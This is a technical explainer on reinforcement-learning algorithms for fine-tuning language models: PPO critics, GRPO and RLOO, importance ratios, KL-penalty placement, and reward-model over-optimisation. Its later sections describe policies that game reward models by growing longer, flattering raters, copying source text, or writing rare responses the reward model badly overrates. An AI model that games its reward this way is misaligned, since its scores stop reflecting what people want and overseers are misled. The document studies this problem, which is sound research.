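Here $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction. The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within the response. In the four-token example without KL charges, the predictions 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 have a loss of 0.353. Predicting their average, 0.425, at every position would lower the loss to 0.331, even if the original predictions were exactly right.

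If the training data contained many continuations of every partial response, the true values would still give the lowest average loss. In practice, most long partial responses appear only once, so the critic has to learn from a single outcome that is the same at every position in the response. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share almost all their text, push the critic's weights in similar directions.

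Their remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three points in a response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and adds a fourth at 95% for long responses. The table shows average accuracy for two Qwen3 models and includes GRPO, which has no critic, for comparison.

| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4B, general reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
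| 8B, mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8B, general reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The gains are large for the smaller model and modest for the larger one, but the explanation for them is less certain. When the critic was trained at three random points, the 4B model scored 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points, like fixed ones, limit the penalty to three predictions, and they usually lie far apart in a response of thousands of tokens, so under the theory they should have helped somewhat. Something about the fixed positions evidently matters, perhaps that with them the critic always learns about the end of a response.

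Other researchers have changed the kind of prediction the critic makes. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces squared-error regression with classification. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a generative critic and reports that it ranks candidate actions more reliably than a standard critic.

### When a critic is worth its cost

A critic reduces noise but can introduce bias, and only noise shrinks when a batch contains more responses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this to predict when PPO should beat a method without a critic. They measure how closely the gradient from a batch of $B$ responses points in the direction of the true gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them:

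$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much single responses vary. The alignment $c$ is the highest cosine any batch size can reach, and a biased critic lowers it. Suppose PPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, while a method without a critic has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. With 100 responses, the cosines are 0.27 for PPO and 0.16 for the other method. With 100,000 responses, they are 0.90 and 0.98. They are equal at about 12,000 responses.

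More than 1,200 training runs broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics with a 3B model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On long computer terminal tasks with a 4B model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes and tied with GRPO at 2,048. As batches grew, the versions of PPO that relied most on the critic's intermediate predictions fell behind first, which is the effect the theory predicts from bias.

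Using a critic can also reduce total computing time. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 compared with 342). At the largest batch size, however, GRPO achieved the same result with 18–29% less computation.

These critics received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem or the tests for a terminal task. A critic in ordinary RLHF lacks this advantage, since no such answer exists for a poem or a piece of advice. The rewards also came from automatic checks, so the batch sizes at which PPO loses its lead may differ with a learned reward model.

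### KL-regularised Q-learning

PPO handles the KL penalty as one more reward for the critic to predict. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, start from the same objective but build the penalty into the definition of a token's value. Rearranged, the soft-value formula for the best policy gives

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s)$$

The KLQ algorithm uses this formula throughout training. The language model supplies the log-ratio and a small additional layer supplies $V$, so together they define a value for every possible next token. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero.

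KLQ then minimises a single squared error between $Q$ and a target built from sampled responses. The error at each token is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,y_t)$$

where $r_t$ no longer includes a KL charge, because the log-ratio inside $Q$ does the same job. In the four-token example, the errors are again 0.08, −0.29, 0.35 and 0.40. KLQ also adds them up with weights that depend on $\lambda$, as GAE does.

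PPO and KLQ use these errors differently. PPO multiplies each token's gradient by its advantage, needs clipping to stop the policy from moving too far, and trains the critic with a separate loss. KLQ adds the weighted errors to the current $Q$ to get a target, then fits $Q$ to it. For token 2, $Q$ is 0.49 and the target is about 0.89 at $\lambda=0.95$, or 0.20 at $\lambda=0$. The model can move $Q$ to the target by changing the token's probability, the value $V$, or both, and the gradient falls to zero once $Q$ gets there.

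Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ is equivalent to a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The proof assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly, whereas real training takes a limited number of gradient steps. The penalty has strength $\beta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how far each target moves from the current $Q$ towards the new estimate. All their experiments used $\alpha=1$, which makes the penalty zero, so the theorem does not show that the tested version limits its updates as PPO does.

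They compared KLQ with PPO on summarising Reddit posts and on writing the final reply in a conversation, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models and learned reward models. The two algorithms reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model and took about the same time, although the settings came from a library where they had been tuned for PPO. When GPT-4o mini compared the outputs, it preferred KLQ's at every KL penalty strength they tested.

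That preference is weak evidence. It rests on only 32 prompts per dataset at each setting, and the researchers had the resources for only a few repeated runs. They suspect that KLQ's treatment of the KL penalty helps the policy generalise, but the reward model's scores show no such benefit. The experiments do show that a token-level method can match PPO at a small scale without a clipped objective or a separate loss for the critic.

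## Updating the response as a single action

PPO uses a critic to give tokens different amounts of credit, but critics take a lot of compute and are often inaccurate. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO drop the critic and give every token in a response the same advantage. They often match or beat PPO, partly because comparing several responses shows which tokens are associated with high scores.

### REINFORCE for a whole response

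Training follows the gradient of the expected reward, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights. For one prompt, the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x)$$

No program can sum over every possible response. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ to turn the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself writes. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so

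$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The baseline $b$ is any number that does not depend on the sampled response. Subtracting it from the reward $R$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, as does subtracting a critic's prediction. The result, $R-b$, is the response's advantage, and it multiplies the gradient of every token. REINFORCE therefore treats the response as a single action only when assigning credit, and the network still learns next-token probabilities.

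Shen and colleagues call crediting every token with the total reward causally coarse, because a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. Leaving out those earlier rewards would fix this, but it changes little in RLHF, where the score comes at the end and the only earlier rewards are KL penalties.

A good baseline reduces noise. If all scores lie between 5 and 7, REINFORCE without a baseline makes every sampled response more likely and learns only because the increase is larger for better ones. A running average of past rewards helps, but it doesn't account for some prompts being harder than others.

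### Baselines from other responses to the same prompt

RLOO and GRPO sample several responses to each prompt and use their scores to set the baseline. For $k$ responses with scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$, the advantages are

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}$$

Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.2. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 1.18.

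| Response | Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.2 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 1.20 | −2.40 | −1.8 | −1.52 |

Response 3 has a positive score, but both methods make it less likely because the others did better on average. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantage always equals the difference between the score and the group mean, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$, which is 4/3 here. Leaving a response's own score out of its baseline therefore changes only the size of the update.

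Dividing by the standard deviation makes a bigger difference. If the four scores were ten times closer together, RLOO's advantages would shrink tenfold and GRPO's would stay the same. With a noisy reward model, GRPO can therefore magnify differences that are only noise. With pass-or-fail rewards, it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. A single success among eight responses has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when four of the eight succeed. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. Lambert notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division to avoid this bias, but that doing so gives less weight to hard problems the policy has only just begun to solve.

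### The case against modelling partial responses

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that RLHF does not need most of PPO. PPO was designed for policies that start from random weights, when gradient estimates are very noisy and one bad update can ruin the policy. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected its gradient estimates to have so little noise that using a critic to reduce it further would not justify the bias the critic adds. They also saw no reason to treat partial responses as states, since the reward model scores only finished responses and each chosen token fully determines the next state.

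They trained Pythia-6.9B on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH). Within each setting, all the methods that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, compared each trained model's outputs with the original responses in the dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output.

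| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

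RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. It also did slightly better than RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy only on the best response in each group. When the researchers added noise to the reward model's scores, RAFT's rewards fell much further than RLOO's.

The researchers also tested parts of PPO separately. With Llama on HH, they tried four values of $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions for unfinished text. Rewards rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 1, where PPO relies on those predictions least. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved performance.

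Comparing vanilla policy gradient with REINFORCE is the best test of whether tokens need to be treated as separate actions. Like PPO, vanilla policy gradient treats each token as an action and uses a critic as its baseline, but it sets $\lambda=1$ and does not clip. It trailed REINFORCE by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Treating the response as one action therefore did no harm, but it explains little of RLOO's lead over PPO. Most of that lead came from removing PPO's other components and from comparing several responses to each prompt.

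The 32-point gap with Llama probably overstates PPO's weakness. PPO's answers in that setting averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the run may have failed. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar shortening with an inaccurate critic and $\lambda=0.95$. A bad critic would also explain why $\lambda=1$ worked best. VinePPO improved on PPO by estimating the values of partial solutions more accurately, so modelling partial responses can help when the estimates are good.

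Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's verdicts against people's, study over-optimisation or try RLOO with tokens as separate actions.

### What later comparisons found

Later experiments support dropping a mediocre critic but not a well-trained one. In the SP³O experiments, GRPO usually beat ordinary PPO, but it never beat PPO with the better-trained critic. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO on longer and more complex tasks.

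The argument from a good starting policy also has a theoretical weakness. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the starting model produces a best response with probability at least 1/6, but REINFORCE still needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the highest reward. The proof uses exact gradients, so the slow convergence is not due to noise.

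A policy can lose its best response even as its average reward rises. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.85, and 0.10 to responses with rewards of 0, 0.9, and 1, for an average reward of 0.865. If each response has its own adjustable score, REINFORCE raises that score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. The increase is proportional to $0.85\times 0.035\approx 0.030$ for the second-best response and $0.10\times 0.135\approx 0.014$ for the best one. The second-best response's score rises so much more that the best response becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Once the best response is very rare, it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and progress stalls.

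A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare. Huang and colleagues instead apply a strong penalty and repeatedly replace the reference model with the latest policy. They prove that this works for a simplified network in which only the final layer is trained. The theorem describes a worst case and does not show how often real training runs collapse. It also gives no reason to prefer the sequential formulation, whose exact gradient is the same.

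### How a shared score can teach individual tokens

Suppose that all four responses in the earlier table begin with "It is", the two best then name Canberra, the other two name Sydney, and all four differ after that. RLOO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the pushes on "It" and "is" cancel exactly. "Canberra" gets a net push of $1.87+0.80=2.67$, and "Sydney" gets −2.67. The update therefore treats the word that matters differently from the shared opening, without needing a critic.

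Long responses soon diverge, so most of their tokens never appear after exactly the same text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, propose that signals still cancel because all the tokens share the network's weights. They trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and measured every token's probability before and after an update. For nearly half the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the response's advantage. Correct and incorrect responses had similar proportions of tokens that became more likely. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained on correct responses alone.

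To explain it, they approximate the change in the log-probability of token $j$ after one small step as

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_k\,(g_j\cdot g_k)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $\eta$ is the step size, $A_k$ is the advantage of the response that contains token $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient of that token's log-probability. Every token can affect every other, and the strength of the effect depends on how well their gradients align. Cheng and colleagues estimated this alignment from the network's last layer. For two occurrences of the same token with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, the estimate is the similarity of their hidden states times $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. This factor is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, but 0.0001 if both are 0.99. For two different tokens, the alignment is usually close to zero. Tokens therefore mainly affect other occurrences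 of the same token whose probability was not already close to 1.

In an experiment to check this, leaving random tokens out of an update lowered a target token's probability about half the time, as expected by chance. Leaving out low-confidence occurrences of the target token lowered its probability about 75% of the time.

Two further experiments suggest that the leftover signal is useful. In the first, training only on correct responses mainly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, which appear in almost every response, while GRPO shifted the increase toward words that express the reasoning. In the second, Cheng and colleagues measured how much a token changed the chance of success by having the model finish the solution many times from just before and just after that token. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely were more valuable on average than those it had made less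 likely, in both correct and incorrect responses. This gap grew with more prompts per batch and more responses per prompt. It shrank or even reversed when nearly all the responses to a prompt were correct or nearly all were incorrect.

The hypothesis also led to two changes in how training divides responses among gradient steps. The first keeps all responses to a prompt in the same step, and the second ensures each step includes enough correct and incorrect responses. Together they raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B. The largest gain came in the run where ordinary GRPO had collapsed during training. Balanced batches could also have helped by making updates less noisy, so the gains alone do not prove that cancellation assigns credit.

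The experiments covered only mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty. Cancellation also favors tokens associated with success, whether or not they cause it. If good explanations of a treaty often contain the same wrong date, GRPO will reinforce that date.

### Importance ratios for tokens and responses

RLOO normally takes one gradient step per batch, so the policy being updated is the one that wrote the responses. GRPO often takes several steps and uses PPO's correction, which weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It therefore combines an advantage for the whole response with ratios for single tokens.

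The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. Over 2,000 tokens, ratios of just 1.01 multiply to about 440 million, so a few responses can dominate the update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

GSPO gives every token in the response this ratio and clips the response as a whole, so the correction applies to the same unit as the reward. Without the root, changes in the probabilities of a few tokens could shift the ratio greatly, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

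Suppose a four-token response has a positive advantage, its token ratios are 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, and clipping begins at 1.2.

| Correction | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratios, as in GRPO | clipped, no gradient | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Full product, without clipping | 1.215 | 1.215 | 1.215 | 1.215 |
| Geometric mean, as in GSPO | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

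GRPO stops learning from token 1, while GSPO keeps learning from all four tokens. Lambert warns that token-level clipping can remove rare but important tokens from the update, such as a key reasoning step to which the model initially assigned a low probability. CISPO, an alternative, caps the weight of such a token, here at 1.2, but keeps its gradient. GSPO can instead drop the whole response from the update when the geometric mean leaves the permitted range. *HISPO* (2026) also criticises GSPO for not distinguishing between segments of a long solution.

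GSPO's ratio is not an exact correction either. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the full product as unbiased but noisy, the token ratio as biased but stable, and GSPO's average as biased but less noisy than the product. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) instead finds that token ratios are unbiased, but for a different objective than the full product.

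These choices probably matter little in ordinary RLHF with short responses and few steps per batch, since clipping was rarely active in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. Lambert notes that GSPO and CISPO came from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models, which are prone to numerical problems, and that smaller experiments show less benefit.

### Length normalisation

The REINFORCE gradient sums the contributions of a response's tokens. The original GRPO averages them within each response, which gives each token in a long response less weight. Lambert describes two alternatives. DAPO, a modified GRPO, divides the sum over the whole batch by the total number of tokens, and Dr. GRPO divides it by a fixed maximum length.

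Suppose a batch contains a good 20-token response with an advantage of +1 and a bad 200-token response with an advantage of −1. Both begin with the same token, and the maximum length is 500 tokens.

| Normalisation | Weight per token, good response | Weight per token, bad response | Net push on the shared first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response (GRPO) | +0.0250 | −0.0025 | +0.0225 |
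| Total tokens in the batch (DAPO) | +0.0045 | −0.0045 | 0 |
| Fixed maximum length (Dr. GRPO) | +0.0010 | −0.0010 | 0 |

With GRPO's averaging, each token in the long bad response gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 20-token response. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making bad answers longer. The averaging also stops the updates to the shared first token from cancelling, so that token becomes more likely only because the bad response was longer. Dividing by the batch total or by a fixed length avoids both problems, but long responses then influence the update more because they contain more tokens. GSPO still has the length effect because its gradient also divides by the response's length.

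### Where to put the KL penalty

RLOO subtracts the KL penalty for the whole response from its score before computing advantages, whereas PPO applies a separate penalty at each token. In the four-token example used to explain PPO, the score was 1.0 and the total penalty was 0.06. RLOO would credit every token with 0.94 before subtracting its baseline. PPO with $\lambda=1$ would credit the end marker with the full 1.0, because all the penalties came earlier. The two approaches have the same average gradient, but RLOO's is noisier because each token's credit includes penalties that the token could not have affected.

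GRPO instead adds an estimate of the penalty to the loss and differentiates it. This can change the average gradient. If $k$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from one sample, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big]$$

The first part arises because a new policy would write different texts, and the second because the estimate for a given text would change. Putting the penalty in the reward includes only the first part, and putting it in the loss includes only the second.

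Researchers use three estimators, called k1, k2 and k3:

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

PPO's per-token KL penalty uses the log-ratio k1. Its average is the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative. The average of k3 is also the KL divergence, and k3 is never negative, which usually makes it less noisy. The average of k2 only approximates the KL divergence.

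Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to the first token's raw score is 0.222. Because the gradient is positive, the penalty lowers that score and pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient if placed in the reward | Gradient if placed in the loss |
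|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.172 | −0.050 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Of the KL estimators k1, k2 and k3, only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the correct gradient for the KL penalty. In the loss, k1 adds noise but no penalty on average. GRPO usually uses k3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL, where the reference model is the first argument. This still pulls the policy toward the reference model, but strikes a different balance between staying close to it and increasing the reward. Using k3 in the reward moves the policy further from the reference model.

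For a full response, even k2 in the loss is incomplete. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that differentiating each token's penalty leaves out the token's effect on later penalties. The loss therefore does not discourage an opening that leads to text where the two models differ greatly. Putting k1 in the reward does, because the later penalties also lower the return credited to the opening.

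### Experiments on KL placement

Tang and Munos found that these errors mattered little when the policy stayed close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$, k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL divergence as the correct token-level gradient. The two directions of KL are nearly equal when the models are similar. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model that was initially very different from it. K3 in the loss made little progress, the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and gradients that included effects on later tokens reduced it faster.

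*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) directly compared placements of k1 and k3. The experiments used RLOO's advantages to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

| Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
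| k3 in the loss | forward KL for each token | stable |

Placing k1 in the reward produced better models than the other stable placement. At $\beta=0.05$, its relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

The comparison used the same $\beta$ for both placements, but this may not restrain the policy equally in each. Accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it acted as a stronger penalty. Shah and colleagues measured the policies' randomness and their forward KL from the reference model, but neither directly explained the gap. They trained with automatically checked answers, so the size of the effect with a learned reward model remains unknown.

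One simple way to correct the gradient is to put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. k3 performed better this way than in its usual loss-only version. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* instead combines k3's value with k2's gradient. This measures the KL divergence more accurately during training, but the policy learns exactly as it would from k2, because only the gradient affects the update.

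All these corrections assume that the current policy generated the responses. Large training systems often break this assumption by generating new responses while still updating the policy on older ones. None of the four placements that Shah and colleagues tested gives a correct gradient in that case. They trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but was unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no KL penalty.

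## Over-optimisation of the reward model and what the KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty can limit how far a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes, but it does not correct them. As training continues, the reward model's score usually keeps rising, while the quality it is meant to measure rises at first and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term over-optimisation only for the stage at which quality falls as the score rises.

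Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*, in the RLHF textbook, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does earn higher scores from the reward model, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and the two have the same variance among the reference model's responses. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score then selects equally for quality and error, so on average half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. More generally, when quality and error are normally distributed, that share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for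 Reward Model Overoptimization*). This kind of selection makes the score overstate quality, but it can't make quality fall.

Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality shifts as training changes the policy. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained the reward model. The model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and no comparison in the data contradicts this. Training the policy then makes its answers longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues saw policies in other experiments write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

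The reward model's overestimates of unfamiliar responses also matter more than its underestimates, because training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer. Once a response is rare, an error in its score has little further effect. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy producing responses like those in the comparison data, where large errors should be rarer.

### Early evidence from sentiment and summaries

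Ziegler and colleagues studied the problem with a reward they knew exactly. A small GPT-2 model continued excerpts from books, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive the text was. They wrote that maximising this score without a constraint would make the continuations incoherent. Policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward but produced less natural text. A classifier trained only to separate good reviews from bad ones will not necessarily give nonsense a low score.

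Stiennon and colleagues measured the decline by training policies with different values of $\beta$ against an early version of their reward model, then asking people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of 250, which is more than 5 nats per token for a summary of 48 tokens, the upper limit for the task. That policy typically gave each token it chose well over a hundred times its reference probability.

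They also found that the larger reward model was biased toward longer summaries, which a policy could exploit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Older automatic measures fail in the same way. ROUGE, which counts the overlap between a summary and a reference text, agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised model but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the policies trained with human feedback. When summaries were selected by ROUGE, quality also peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they were selected with a reward model.

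Even if a reward model predicted its raters' choices perfectly, those choices would still differ from what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters liked these summaries, perhaps because they could quickly take copying as a sign of accuracy. Similarly, Lambert describes how training can reinforce flattery when raters value support over accuracy. A KL penalty limits how far such habits spread, but it restricts improvements in the same way.

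### Gao and colleagues' fitted curves

Human ratings are too expensive for tracing many such curves, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on a proxy's scores using PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and tracked the gold score.

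They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and a score of 0 is the starting policy's average. If we invent the values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 nats, then falls to 0.8 at 100 nats and to zero at 148. Whatever the constants, the reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at its peak, and the best-of-$n$ curve does so at four times.

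Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies delayed the decline. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $a$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

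The formula also predicts the effect of collecting new labels during training. If training is split into $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, and both constants stay the same, the final score rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the invented example, two stages would raise the score at 100 nats from 0.8 to 3.6. Gao and colleagues warn that this cannot hold for arbitrarily large $k$, and it is a strong assumption that each new reward model is as hard to exploit as the last.

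In this design the gold model stands in for people, so the study leaves out any gap between people's labels and what they actually want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may share errors. But the curve also appears outside this setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline in quality.

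### A penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence from the reference model, policies reached the same gold score for every strength of KL penalty they tried, including none. If the penalty made the reward model harder to exploit, it should have raised that score. It raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between the apparent and the real gain. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training earlier.

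Lambert states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but describes no experiment that shows this. Gao and colleagues' measurement is better evidence, though it comes from a single setup and they saw signs that it could be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping slows the policy's movement even without a KL penalty, so their unpenalised runs were still somewhat restrained.

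In practice, a penalised run settles near some distance from the reference model, whereas an unpenalised run keeps moving until someone stops it. Choosing either $\beta$ or the stopping point requires an outside measure of quality. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that tuning $\beta$ was important for PPO's performance.

Improving the reward model addresses the cause of over-optimisation directly, but the benefit can be narrow. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the policy's accuracy on primary-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, but its average over all their tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

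### Rare responses with enormous errors

A policy can exploit the reward model heavily even when the KL divergence is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence with no real improvement. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

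A policy can exploit the reward model by very occasionally writing a response that the reward model extremely overrates. This example simplifies one of theirs. Under the reference model, an error larger than $t$ has probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case. The new policy behaves like the reference model, except that it raises the probability of an error larger than $t$ to $1/t^{0.8}$.

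| Threshold $t$ | Share of such responses | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Heavy tail: rise in average score | Light tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.057 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
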